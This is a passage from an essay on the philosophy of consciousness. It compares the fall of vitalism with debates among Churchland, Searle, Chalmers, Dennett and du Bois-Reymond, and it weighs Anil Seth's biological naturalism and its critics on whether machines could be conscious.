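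Searle had said that he meant something else, namely that a pain has subjective features and a pattern of firing neurons has none. Churchland replied that this assumed the conclusion. He noted that light does not seem at all like fields oscillating a million billion times a second, though that is what it is. He also compared Searle's mistake to one in a microwave cookbook, which said that microwaves make molecules move, that the movement causes friction and that the friction causes heat. The cookbook was wrong because the movement of the molecules already *is* the heat.

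One reader, William Dowling of Rutgers University, wrote in to say that this missed the difficulty. Nobody doubts that physics explains the heat of a stove, he argued, but how the heat feels to John when he holds his hand over it remains unexplained. Churchland had tried to answer this in the review. He said that physicists' theory of heat leaves out heat's effects on consciousness, just as it leaves out heat's effects on the economy of Peru, and that both cases call for another theory. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because economists know roughly what an explanation of Peru's output would look like. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, holds that for any function scientists explain, they can still ask why experience accompanies it.

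Churchland made the comparison systematic in "The Rediscovery of Light", which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 1996. He took ten arguments that consciousness is irreducible, seven from Searle and three from Chalmers and the philosopher Frank Jackson, and wrote a matching argument about light for each. Searle, for example, distinguished the real meaning of thoughts from the borrowed meaning of words on a page. Churchland's imaginary opponent of Maxwell distinguishes the real visibility of light from the borrowed visibility of stones and houses, and infers that no theory of invisible fields could account for it. The conclusions about light are false, so Churchland asked why anyone should trust the original arguments. Churchland (2011) was still arguing with philosophers who accept that light is electromagnetic waves but think that the qualities of experience can never be explained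 that way.

The parallels are ingenious, and they show that an argument can feel compelling and still be worthless. They work less well where an argument depends on how things seem to somebody. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic waves, they could leave the way light looks to scientists who study the eye and brain. Those scientists have to explain it, so they cannot set it aside as the physicists did.

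Neuroscientists may find that a conscious state is a certain process in the brain, just as light is a certain process in electric and magnetic fields. But that would do little to support strong AI. A computer can solve Maxwell's equations for a lamp to any accuracy without lighting the room. If consciousness is like light in this respect too, Churchland is right that it is a brain process, but Searle is also right that running a program isn't enough to produce it.

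## Life and consciousness: does the fall of vitalism carry over?

Philosophers compare consciousness with life more often than with light. People found it mysterious that matter could be alive until biologists worked out what cells do. Perhaps the same will happen with consciousness. If it does, brains will turn out to produce minds by ordinary physical and chemical processes. Whether a machine made of other materials could have a mind is a separate question.

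### "We've been in this situation before"

In *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), John Searle argued that it should seem no more mysterious for the brain, a lump of matter with the texture of oatmeal, to be conscious than for some other lump of matter to be alive. He returned to the comparison in a recorded 1996 lecture, responding to pessimists who said it would take a scientific revolution to explain how the firing of neurons causes feelings. "We've been in this situation before in the history of science," he said, in LaPorte's transcription. He thought biologists had developed such a rich theory of how living things work that people can now hardly understand what the vitalists found so puzzling.

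Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, remembered a vitalist who had taught her biology at school. (To hornswoggle someone is to trick them.) He could not imagine how anyone could get a living thing out of dead molecules such as proteins, fats and sugars, and he thought it obvious that biology and chemistry would never solve the problem. Churchland believes that many philosophers reason about consciousness in the same way, and she identified the mistake as a standard fallacy, the argument from ignorance:

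1. Scientists understand very little about a certain phenomenon.
2. So nobody will ever explain it, or nobody will explain it in terms of a certain kind of thing, such as neurons.

The second line does not follow from the first. Churchland added that inserting "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" doesn't help, because that is only a fact about the speaker. Aristotle, for example, could not imagine how an egg turns into an animal.

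She also argued that people who know little about a subject are bad at telling which of its problems are hard. Before 1953, many biologists expected to learn how proteins fold before they learned how parents pass traits to their offspring. The discovery of DNA's structure that year gave the basic answer about inheritance, but nobody could reliably predict a protein's folded shape until DeepMind's AlphaFold did so in 2020. Another of her examples is the orbit of Mercury, which turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Churchland says that people before 1900 thought this problem trivial, though it took Einstein to solve it. They took it more seriously than she suggests. Simon Newcomb, the astronomer who doubted flying machines, measured the discrepancy and seriously considered that Newton's law of gravity might be slightly wrong.

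Churchland's argument is a good answer to anyone who calls consciousness inexplicable just because nobody has explained it. It is weaker against philosophers who have some other reason, and by 1996 one of them had offered a reason that many people found persuasive.

### Easy problems and the hard problem

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers divided the problems of consciousness into two groups and called one of them the easy problems. They include how people tell things apart and react to them, how they pay attention, how they report what is in their minds, and how being awake differs from being asleep. He meant "easy" partly as a joke, since he expected the details to take a century or two. But each of these problems concerns how a system performs a function, by which he meant any causal role in producing behaviour. To explain a function, a scientist has to find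 the mechanism that performs it, and neuroscientists know how to look for mechanisms.

The hard problem is explaining why the processing in the brain comes with experience. When light of a certain wavelength reaches a person's eye, the visual system classifies it, and the person can say "red" and also experiences a vivid colour. Chalmers asked why this processing does not go on "in the dark", with no inner feel.

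One of Chalmers's examples was a theory by Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Neurons in different parts of the visual system respond to an object's colour and its shape, and the brain has to combine the two. Crick and Koch suggested that these neurons fire in time with one another, 35 to 75 times a second, and that these rhythms are the basis of consciousness. Chalmers granted, for the sake of argument, that they might be right. The theory would then explain how the brain combines colour with shape, and perhaps how it stores the result in memory, but it would leave open why combining and storing should feel like anything.

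In 1983, the philosopher Joseph Levine used the term "explanatory gap" for the lack of any account that explains why a given brain process feels the way it does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, even a complete physical description of a creature seems to leave open whether the creature is conscious.

LaPorte explains the gap by comparing pain with digestion. A chemist who knows how the substances in food react with stomach juices cannot accept that these reactions take place but deny that the stomach digests the food, because digestion is just breaking food down into substances the body can use. If a stomach in the right condition failed to digest its contents, the chemist would have to conclude that something was wrong with the supposed laws of chemistry. Now suppose doctors believe that pain always goes with the firing of certain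 nerve fibres, called C-fibres, and then find a wounded soldier who tastes beer when his C-fibres fire. They would have to give up the rule connecting C-fibres with pain, but they could keep everything they believed about how neurons make one another fire.

Chalmers turned the difficulty into an argument about what physical theories can do:

1. A physical theory fully explains something only if the thing follows from the theory, as digestion follows from chemistry.
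2. Physical theories describe structures and how they change, so only facts about structures and functions follow from them.
3. Experience is something more than structure and function, because a person can suppose without contradiction that any given physical process took place with no experience at all.
4. So no purely physical theory will fully explain experience.

David Chalmers proposed to treat experience as a basic feature of the world, like mass or electric charge, and to look for extra laws connecting it with physical processes. His own precedent was the work of nineteenth-century physicists, who failed to explain electricity and magnetism in purely mechanical terms and eventually added charge and electromagnetic forces to the list of basic things.

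This is different from the argument from ignorance, since the first two steps are about what a physical explanation is and would be just as true if neuroscience were finished. But Churchland also attacked the third step. She thought that imagining brain processes without experience shows only that someone believes this is possible. She borrowed Crick's comparison to a person who claims to imagine a gas that stays cold although its molecules are moving fast, which would not worry any physicist.

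In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers responds to comparisons with heat. He argues that everything hot things do to their surroundings follows from the motion of their molecules, so the only thing a person might imagine away is the feeling of heat, which is itself an experience.

Some materialists accept the explanatory gap but deny that we can infer anything from it about what exists. They think pain is a brain process, and that people cannot see why because they think about pain and neurons using unrelated concepts. If they are right, brains could produce minds by ordinary mechanisms even if the gap never closed.

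### Dennett's imaginary vitalist

Dennett used vitalism to argue that dividing the problems of consciousness into easy and hard ones was a mistake. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), he repeated a parody, first published five years earlier, of an imaginary vitalist. The vitalist accepts that molecular biologists will explain reproduction, development, growth, metabolism, self-repair and defence against disease, and calls these the easy problems of life. He says the really hard problem is life itself, since he can imagine something that did all these things but wasn't alive. Dennett thought the only possible reply was that the vitalist could not really imagine this. In Dennett's view, something that grows, feeds, repairs itself and reproduces is alive, and there is nothing more to explain.

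Few people would side with this vitalist. Dennett's challenge to Chalmers was to say how his own position was any better.

Chalmers had already answered this in 1995. He wrote that the vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform the functions of living things, such as reproduction and complex adaptive behaviour. They assumed that these functions were what needed explaining, so their doubts disappeared once biologists found mechanisms that performed them. Chalmers accepted that physical mechanisms could perform the functions associated with consciousness, but he asked what else a theory would have to explain after it had explained all of them.

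Chalmers also contrasted experience with the vital spirit. Vitalists introduced the spirit as a hypothesis to explain how organisms did certain things, so biologists could drop it when they found a better explanation. Experience is itself one of the things a theory has to explain, so scientists cannot get rid of it by finding a better theory of something else. In 1997 he said more bluntly that there had never been a hard problem of life, "even for vitalists", and that it was no accident Dennett had had to imagine one.

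The vitalists discussed earlier mostly support his view. Driesch wanted to know how a machine could turn half an embryo into a whole larva, and Pasteur wanted to know how anything but living yeast could ferment sugar. Even Dennett partly agreed, writing in the same article that nobody would have taken vitalism seriously "for a minute" if vitalists had not had phenomena such as metabolism and reproduction to explain.

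That admission limits what the parody can show. Searle and Patricia Churchland used vitalism as a precedent, a real case in which people were puzzled and then stopped being puzzled. Dennett's vitalist is an invented figure, like the man in the luminous room, and the parody would work just as well if nobody had ever held such a view. It shows that "I can imagine all the functions without the thing itself" is sometimes a worthless argument, but it does not add a case to the record of failed impossibility claims.

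### Subtracting the functions

Dennett denied that consciousness was a special case. He thought Chalmers had only repeated his own claim that experience is more than a set of functions, without giving any reason to believe it. In Dennett's view, the functions themselves made people wonder about consciousness. To show this, he listed what impressed him about his own mind. He could call up fantasies, and a vivid memory of the death of someone he loved could move him to tears. He could keep only a few things in mind at once, and he could not catch himself choosing his words. All of these, he said, are abilities, inabilities and tendencies to react. Without them, nothing would be left except some people's conviction that there is a further quality, which could not delight or annoy anybody or remind them of anything.

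Chalmers replied that the list left out the most obvious items. When he examined his own mind, he noticed the look of the scene in front of him and the feeling of an emotion well before he noticed any ability to be moved to tears. He also thought the subtraction proved too little, and borrowed an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. A colour without its hue might not be a colour at all, but it would not follow that a colour is nothing but its hue. In the same way, experience might be impossible without certain functions and still be more than those functions.

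Rosenberg's example is a fair answer to the subtraction, but it doesn't answer Dennett's main complaint, because Chalmers did assume from the start that there is something besides functions to explain. Chalmers admitted this, but said that most people agree with him, including most respondents to informal surveys at Dennett's own university, so anyone who denies it needs a strong argument. Dennett parodied that sort of evidence too, with what he called cutism: some things are plainly cute and others plainly aren't, and it is hard to say why, so perhaps physicists should add cuteness to mass and charge. He wanted Chalmers to produce independent evidence for experience, as physicists had for their basic quantities. Chalmers replied that the evidence for experience is experience itself, just as the evidence for space and time is itself about space and time.

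Both men think that a biologist who has explained what living things do has explained life, so their dispute is no longer about vitalism. They disagree about whether explaining what conscious beings do would also explain consciousness, and no fact about the history of biology could settle that.

Dennett's second comparison has more basis in history. He invented a neuroscientist called Crock, who says he has explained much about vision but has put aside the question of how the brain understands what it sees. Dennett wrote that brain scientists used to make this mistake. They thought of vision as a kind of television, in which the eyes sent a picture to a screen inside the head and understanding began afterwards. In fact the analysis begins in the retina, so the supposedly separate problem of understanding disappears as scientists solve the smaller ones. Here a problem that looked large and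 separate really did turn out to be neither. But it was a problem about how the brain analyses an image, which is one of Chalmers's easy problems. The example makes it more reasonable to suspect that the hard problem will also disappear, though it does not show that it will.

### A vitalist who was not imaginary

The philosopher Brian Garrett has looked for real vitalists who reasoned like Dennett's imagined one. In *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, Garrett (2006) sides with Dennett against Chalmers and argues that the comparison with vitalism has merit. One promising candidate is the English botanist Nehemiah Grew, whom Garrett (2003) had studied alongside other early vitalists and their mechanist opponents in *Vitalism and teleology in the natural philosophy of Nehemiah Grew (1641–1712)*.

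In *Cosmologia Sacra* (1701), Grew argued that no arrangement of matter could produce life. He reasoned that the parts of a watch are no more alive assembled than in a heap. He wrote that an ear cannot hear just by being an organ, any more than an artificial ear could. Adding nerves to the ear and a brain to the nerves only adds one body to another, and none of these bodies can make the others live, however intricate the result.

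Grew sounds much more like Dennett's vitalist than Driesch does. He thought that even the best possible bodily machinery would lack something. *Vitalistic Approaches to Life in Early Modern England* (2015) describes two groups of seventeenth-century vitalists who disagreed about almost everything. Grew and the philosophers Henry More and Ralph Cudworth thought that life came from something distinct from matter, whereas Margaret Cavendish, Anne Conway and the physician Francis Glisson did not separate the two. Yet both groups held that life was irreducible, so Chalmers's claim that no vitalist ever believed this is too strong.

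But Grew chose hearing as his example, and hearing is partly an experience. What he called the "vital world" included sense and mind. When he said that an ear and a brain could not make a living thing, he may have meant that they could not by themselves make anything that hears as people do, which is close to the hard problem. Chalmers had allowed for this by saying that life involves no further property that needs explaining, "leaving aside consciousness itself". A clear counterexample would be a vitalist who said the same as Grew about something that presumably feels nothing, such as a cabbage. Grew's remark about the watch comes nearest, since nobody expects a watch to feel anything. But a watch doesn't grow or reproduce either, so a mechanist could agree that it isn't alive and explain why.

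The early vitalists also raise a subtler doubt about Chalmers's reply. To a modern reader, it seems a plain mistake to explain everything that a cell does and then ask whether it is alive, but perhaps only because biologists have succeeded. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith remarks that biology textbooks describe what living things typically do without taking much of a stand on which of these activities make up life. Biologists can leave that question open because no large mystery remains. In Grew's day, "life" may have seemed to name a single thing beyond these activities, and the word may have changed its meaning as biologists explained them. If so, people might one day stop using "experience" for a single extra thing too. Chalmers would say that they had changed the subject, but a seventeenth-century vitalist could have made the same objection about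 "life".

### Doubts that more biology never answered

LaPorte thinks the history of vitalism doesn't support Searle's optimism. In his view, the puzzles that scientists solved, about organic compounds and the growth of embryos, were always open to experiment. People ask how *any possible* mechanism could produce consciousness, but the vitalists who raised those puzzles were not asking that kind of question.

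Some vitalists also asked how matter could be conscious. L. R. Wheeler, who published a defence of vitalism in 1939, used sensation and consciousness as one of his main arguments, and he also appealed to free will. Searle hoped biology would remove this puzzle about consciousness, but LaPorte points out that it did not. If it had, Searle would not need a precedent, because somebody would already have answered his question. The vitalists' puzzle about consciousness remains unsolved because it is the same as Searle's, and the puzzles that biologists did solve were unlike it.

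This is the strongest objection to using vitalism as a precedent for consciousness, but LaPorte overstates it. He counts Driesch among those who asked only which mechanisms exist, when Driesch in fact asked how any machine could do certain things, a question Wolpert and von Neumann later answered. Because Driesch was asking about a function, his case supports Chalmers's account of vitalism, though it weakens LaPorte's.

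LaPorte also said that he knew of no more hopeful precedent. He thought emergentism might be a better place to look than vitalism, but he expected to find only the technical mistakes of particular philosophers there. The chemical bond is a better precedent than he expected. Heitler and London's calculation is probably the place to start for anyone who wants a case in which scientists bridged an apparent gap in explanation, though it did not explain the smell of ammonia.

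### "We shall not know"

The sense of mystery about consciousness does not seem to be a leftover of vitalism, because one of the strongest opponents of vital forces shared it. Emil du Bois-Reymond, a physiologist in Berlin who pioneered the study of electricity in nerves, wrote in 1842 that he and his friend Ernst Brücke had sworn to establish that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act in an organism. Thirty years later he told a congress of German scientists and doctors in Leipzig that they would never explain consciousness.

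He based his argument on a mind imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows the position and motion of every particle and can calculate everything the particles will do. If this mind studied a human brain, du Bois-Reymond said, it could follow every atom but would find no intelligible connection between the atoms' movements and the fact that somebody feels pain, tastes something sweet, smells a rose or sees red. He thought this held for the simplest sensation of the simplest animal as much as for human thought. Scientists were used to saying *ignoramus*, "we do not know", but he said that on this question they had to say *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know".

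Du Bois-Reymond was just as definite that life was different from consciousness. He considered the origin of the first organisms only an extremely difficult problem in mechanics. In an 1880 lecture he listed seven riddles about the world. He expected science to make progress on the origin of life and the apparent design in nature, but he put the origin of simple sensations among the riddles that nobody would ever solve.

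Du Bois-Reymond also criticised the zoologist Carl Vogt's remark that the brain produces thoughts roughly as the liver produces bile or the kidneys urine, which had scandalised readers in the 1840s. He did not mind the indignity of the comparison, but objected that someone who knows how a gland is built can understand why it secretes what it does, while nobody could understand thought from the structure of the brain in that way. LaPorte made much the same point 136 years later by contrasting pain with digestion.

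When du Bois-Reymond gave his Leipzig lecture in 1872, biologists did not know how inheritance worked or how an embryo took shape, and Buchner's yeast juice was 25 years away. Yet he already classed life as explainable and consciousness as not, so the later success of biology cannot be the only reason people separate the two. His lecture is the best historical evidence in this dispute that Chalmers's distinction is more than hindsight.

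It is much weaker evidence that he was right about consciousness. *Ignorabimus* is an armchair impossibility claim. Du Bois-Reymond could see no connection between atoms and sensations, so he concluded that nobody ever would. He also placed the nature of matter and force beyond human knowledge. Physicists have since learned an enormous amount about both, though he could have replied that they have learned only what matter does, not what it is. His forecast about consciousness has lasted more than 150 years. That would be a reason to give up under Newcomb's rule about long-sought inventions, but the Wright brothers' success showed that the rule is unreliable.

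### Brains, and machines of another kind

Nothing in the dispute so far has been about machines in particular. An explanation of how brains produce experience would show that some matter can have a mind. It would say nothing about silicon until somebody worked out which features of the brain were doing the work. People's answers to the two questions also vary independently:

| | Can ordinary mechanism explain how brains produce experience? | Could a machine made of other materials have experiences? |
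|---|---|---|
| Searle | Yes, once scientists understand the processes | Yes in principle, but not just by running a program |
| Patricia Churchland | Nobody knows enough to rule it out | In 1990 she had hopes for machines built like brains |
| Dennett | Yes, by explaining the functions | Yes, if it performs the same functions |
| Chalmers | Not without extra laws | Yes, if it is organised like a brain |
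| Du Bois-Reymond | No, and nobody ever will | He expected minds only where there was nervous tissue |

Du Bois-Reymond's answer to the second question comes from a remark about the idea that the universe has a soul. He said that before believing this, a scientist would ask to see a mass of nerve cells somewhere in the universe, large enough for a mind of that size and supplied with warm arterial blood at the proper pressure. He was mocking the idea, but he assumed without argument that minds need nerves.

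Only Dennett's use of vitalism supports a positive answer to both questions. If being conscious is like being alive, and being alive is just a matter of performing certain functions, then anything that performs the right functions is conscious, whatever it is made of. Searle used the same precedent to support a positive answer only to the first, and he was justified in stopping there, because biologists gave up vitalism without anyone having made a living thing out of different materials. Every organism they have studied consists of cells with much the same carbon chemistry. When Craig Venter's team gave a bacterium a laboratory-made genome in 2010, they had to put it into a cell that was already alive. So the fall of vitalism is a precedent for explaining how a natural process works, but hardly one for producing it in steel or silicon.

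Chalmers rejected the comparison with vitalism and still thought that a silicon brain would be conscious. He and Searle argued about this in The New York Review of Books in May 1997. Chalmers's claim was that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experience. His book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) supports it with a thought experiment along these lines:

1. Suppose that the claim is false, so that a patch of neurons and a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job produce different experiences. With the neurons a person sees red, and with the circuit the same person sees blue.
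2. A surgeon fits the person with both, and with a switch that puts one or the other in charge.
3. When someone throws the switch back and forth, the person's experience changes from red to blue and back again.
4. The rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person goes on saying that nothing has changed, and acts accordingly.
5. It is very hard to believe that anybody could fail to notice such a change. So the experiences are probably the same.

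Searle replied that the argument depends on an ambiguity in "notice". In step 4, the machinery that produces reports registers no difference. That doesn't settle whether the person consciously notices one, and someone who thinks experience can change without a change in behaviour will say that it does here. He also argued that organisation and experience do not match, because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can leave conscious patients completely paralysed, so that they behave as unconscious people do. Chalmers had a good answer to the second point. His claim was about systems that work alike on the inside as well as the outside, and a paralysed patient's brain does not work like an unconscious person's.

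The first point is harder to answer. Step 5 relies on what people find hard to believe, so Mill's warning about the inconceivable applies to it as much as to any argument against machines. Searle allowed that an artificial brain might cause consciousness, as an artificial heart pumps blood. He thought engineers would first have to learn how synapses and ion channels produce it in real brains, and that more general principles might come later.

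Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only machines that copy the brain's organisation in detail, with a chip doing the job of each neuron or small group of neurons. He told Searle he was not claiming that systems organised differently are unconscious, but he had no argument that they are conscious either. Almost every computer ever built is organised very differently from a brain.

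## Is it a new vitalism to say that only living things can be conscious?

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks that a machine would probably have to be alive to be conscious. He calls this view biological naturalism, a name he took from Searle. In Seth's version, only living systems can be conscious, though many of them, such as bacteria, may not be. Anyone who knows how vitalism ended may suspect that he has revived it by saying about consciousness what vitalists once said about growth and fermentation.

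He made his case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted for publication with replies from other researchers. He also made it in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a prize-winning essay that the magazine Noema published in January 2026. He admits that he has no conclusive argument and that most researchers disagree with him.

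### Software, hardware and neurons

Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is sufficient for consciousness. If this view is true, experience depends on the program and not on the material that runs it. Engineers keep the two separate in computers so that a program gives the same results on any suitable machine. Seth finds no such separation in brains. For example, the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, which carries signals by passing straight through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an enormous number of places.

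These details matter for Chalmers's thought experiment, in which a silicon circuit does exactly the same job as a patch of neurons. Seth thinks no such circuit could exist, because neurons clear their own waste, so a perfect substitute would need a metabolism too, and silicon is unsuited to having one. He may be right, but this is an engineering forecast, like Newcomb's about flight, and the substitute might not have to be perfect. People lose neurons throughout their lives and stay conscious. The substitute would still have to preserve whatever consciousness depends on, and nobody knows what that is.

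Seth also argues that computers and brains relate differently to time. An algorithm is a series of steps, and it stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between them. A brain cannot pause like that, because its cells have to keep working to avoid falling apart.

Some devices do their jobs without computing anything. Seth gives the example of a steam engine's governor, which he borrows from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam. Seth also describes chips whose circuits the researcher Adrian Thompson designed by a process modelled on evolution. Some circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to prevent this by evolving them in fridges.

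Both examples support Seth's claim that a device's material can affect what it does, but they give no reason to think that the material has to be alive, since the governor is metal and Thompson's chips were silicon.

### From prediction to staying alive

Seth's argument that life matters to consciousness begins with perception. According to a family of theories called predictive processing, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals, checks its predictions against those signals and corrects the guess. Seth thinks people consciously perceive the brain's best guess, and he calls perception a "controlled hallucination".

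The brain makes similar guesses about the body, including its heart rate and the oxygen in its blood. These guesses mainly help it control the body, since a brain that can predict blood pressure can also keep it in a safe range. Seth sees emotions as perceptions of how well the body is staying alive. He thinks their role in control explains why they feel good or bad, while the sight of a coffee cup mostly just tells a person where the cup is.

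Every cell also keeps itself alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts and the membrane around them. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory does not do this, because it makes cars rather than its own machines and walls.

To connect cells with perception, Seth uses the free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. A living thing survives by staying within a narrow range of states, and the theory measures how unexpected a signal is by its surprise, −ln p, where p is the signal's probability. If a creature expects a normal body temperature with probability 0.9 and a dangerous fever with probability 0.01, the surprise of the normal reading is about 0.1 and that of the fever about 4.6. An organism usually cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can work with a related quantity:

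free energy = −ln p(s) + D

Here p(s) is the probability of the sensory signals s according to the organism's model of the world. D measures how far the organism's guess about the causes of the signals is from the best possible guess. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. The organism can reduce free energy by improving its guess, which lowers D, or by acting to get less surprising signals, as an overheated animal does when it moves into the shade.

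Seth suggests that cells reduce free energy when they maintain themselves, and that brains do so when they perceive. He thinks these may be the same process in some physical sense, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute this. If he is right, perception grows out of metabolism, and a computer that only runs a prediction program lacks the self-maintenance that predictions serve in living things.

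Someone could accept nearly all of this and still expect conscious computers. Seth himself distinguishes two claims: that people can understand human consciousness only by remembering that humans are living things, and the stronger claim that consciousness depends on living matter. Saad argues in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that many views linking biology closely to consciousness don't settle whether AI could be conscious.

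One simpler reason Seth gives for the stronger claim is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is some evidence, but before Wöhler's experiments, all the urea chemists had obtained also came from living things.

He lays out five possibilities:

| Possibility | What consciousness depends on | What a conscious machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Along for the ride | Computation, with consciousness arriving as systems become intelligent | More intelligence |
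| Theory-based | Particular computations, which a correct theory would identify | A program designed to perform them |
| Substrate-dependent computation | Computations that only some materials can perform | Suitable hardware, perhaps brain-like chips |
| Weak dependence on material | Processes other than computation, such as electric fields or precise timing | A material in which the same processes can occur |
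| Strong dependence on material | Properties of living matter itself, such as metabolism | To be alive |

Seth leans towards the last row. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely along current lines of development but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

### A missing premise

The philosopher Leonard Dung replied to Seth by setting out the reasoning in a form that *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports:

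1. Only living systems can have a certain feature.
2. That feature is necessary for consciousness.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

Seth suggests several candidates for the feature, including self-production and the electric fields that mitochondria generate. Dung complains that Seth gives no reason to think any of them is necessary for consciousness. In his own reply, Matthias Michel makes the related objection that conscious organisms may be good at minimising free energy, but so are "sponges, bacteria and yeast". People also digest food and fight infections because they have living bodies, and they are not aware of doing so.

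Michel's examples show that self-maintenance isn't enough for consciousness, as Seth had already said. It could still be necessary, just as a candle needs air to burn even though air is often present where nothing is burning. We can confirm that a candle needs air by removing the air and seeing the flame go out. Stopping a brain's metabolism ends consciousness, but it also ends everything else the brain does, including any computation, so we can't use that experiment to decide between Seth's view and the one he is attacking.

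Other biological naturalists doubt that prediction is the right link between life and mind. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general position but objects that animals act to get things done, whether or not the results surprise them. A male funnel-web spider spends nearly all his life in a den, ambushing passing prey. Staying there would minimize surprises, but no female will come to him, so he must eventually risk leaving to breed. Seth had answered a similar objection in his book *Being You* by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction is not a way of keeping anything the same. His other example is a coral that releases its eggs and sperm into the sea. The coral will never find out whether the timing was good, so success cannot make its future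 sensations more predictable.

These cases are a serious problem for the claim that all life is a matter of minimising surprise, but less of one for Seth's account of emotion, which needs only the idea that brains use prediction to regulate bodies. *Steam-engine naturalism*, another reply, also objects to his use of predictive processing and the free energy principle. However, it overstates his position by describing him as trying to refute the possibility of artificial consciousness.

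### Meat and brain rhythms

The philosopher Ned Block has defended a more cautious position. According to the podcast Mindscape, he has long argued that consciousness involves more than the functions that connect inputs with outputs. In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025), he distinguished a role from the physical mechanism that realises it. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when hit. A wine glass and a dry biscuit both play that role, but different structures make them break.

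Block thinks supporters of computational functionalism have been too quick to assume that consciousness depends on computational roles, without properly considering that it might depend on the biological mechanisms that play those roles in animals. If roles matter most, a sophisticated AI system is a better candidate for consciousness than a very simple animal, but the reverse is true if the biological mechanisms matter most.

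Many people find it hard to see why it should matter what a mind is made of. Mill's warning about the inconceivable applies to them too. Being unable to imagine why living tissue would matter is a poor reason to accept computational functionalism, just as being unable to imagine a feeling machine is a poor reason to reject it.

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) clarifies his version of biological naturalism. He claims that what a system does inside depends on its material, not that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness because they are made of different materials. He can therefore accept Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, while denying that any program could give an ordinary computer the organisation of a brain.

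His main example is the brain's slow electrical rhythms, which spread across large regions as charged particles move back and forth through cell membranes. These rhythms affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythms. They change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, in flies and octopuses as well as people. In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues could tell from a fly's brain rhythms which object it was attending to. When the researchers used a reward circuit in its brain to switch its attention to a less interesting object, the rhythms changed too.

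That experiment shows that the rhythms accompany attention, not that they produce it. Many neuroscientists think the rhythms are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Godfrey-Smith admits this and points to better evidence from people, whose performance on memory tasks improves when a device on the scalp makes a certain slow rhythm more synchronised. But those tasks test memory rather than experience, so even this evidence is far from showing that the rhythms produce experience.

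A computer can calculate how the rhythms would behave without having them. Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine might have them if engineers built its hardware with something like cell membranes, and the size and shape of the parts affected the rhythms. He says such a machine "might not be fully alive". His view therefore gives a reason to doubt that today's computers are conscious, but it doesn't make life itself a requirement for consciousness.

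Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness* (2026) that biological naturalists often don't make clear which property of animals computers lack, or why it matters. Godfrey-Smith names a property but has only the beginnings of an answer to why it matters. Many things affect a person's experience at once, including mood, background noise and how the body feels, and he thinks a large rhythm that many influences can alter has "the right shape" to explain this.

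### "Neo-vitalistic magic"

Seth expected people to accuse him of vitalism, and he repeatedly says he relies on no "neo-vitalistic magic". In the same article he uses the fall of vitalism as a hopeful precedent, as Searle and Patricia Churchland did. He expects the mystery of consciousness to fade as scientists learn to explain, predict and control it, though he calls the comparison imperfect. Chalmers's reply to such comparisons is that the vitalists were puzzled only about functions. This reply is harder for Seth to resist than for Dennett, because Seth agrees that consciousness is not mainly about what a system does.

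The claim that only living things can be conscious is not vitalism, if vitalism means belief in something beyond physics and chemistry. Driesch's entelechy was supposed to be such a thing. Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on membranes, electric fields or chemical reactions, all of which biologists can measure. He also allows that something could be alive without being made of carbon compounds.

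However, some of the claims that failed along with vitalism did not involve anything mysterious either. Pasteur tied fermentation to living yeast, but it needed only some of the cell's contents and could occur in Buchner's yeast juice. Seth could be making the same mistake. Perhaps consciousness needs only one feature of living brains, such as Godfrey-Smith's rhythms, and could occur without the rest of life.

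Even so, that would not show that computational functionalism is true. Buchner still needed enzymes to ferment sugar, and a program that calculates every step of fermentation makes no alcohol. The fall of vitalism showed that living matter works by ordinary mechanisms, which leaves open whether other mechanisms can do the same things.

The history therefore counts against only one premise of Seth's reasoning as Dung set it out, that only living systems can have a certain feature. Vitalists said the same about making organic compounds, fermenting sugar and reproducing, and they were wrong. Seth's contrast between a cell and a factory is close to Kant's contrast between an organism and a watch, and von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself is a reason to be careful with both. The history doesn't count against the premise that the feature is necessary for consciousness, because no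 experiment on yeast or urea could have tested it.

### Simulated cells and artificial ones

Self-production is a good place to test the premise, because people have already put it on a computer. In 1974 Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the Chilean biologists who introduced the idea of autopoiesis, published a model of it with their colleague Ricardo Uribe. The model works on a grid:

1. Simple particles wander about, and a catalyst turns pairs of them into links.
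2. The links join into a chain, which sometimes closes into a ring around the catalyst.
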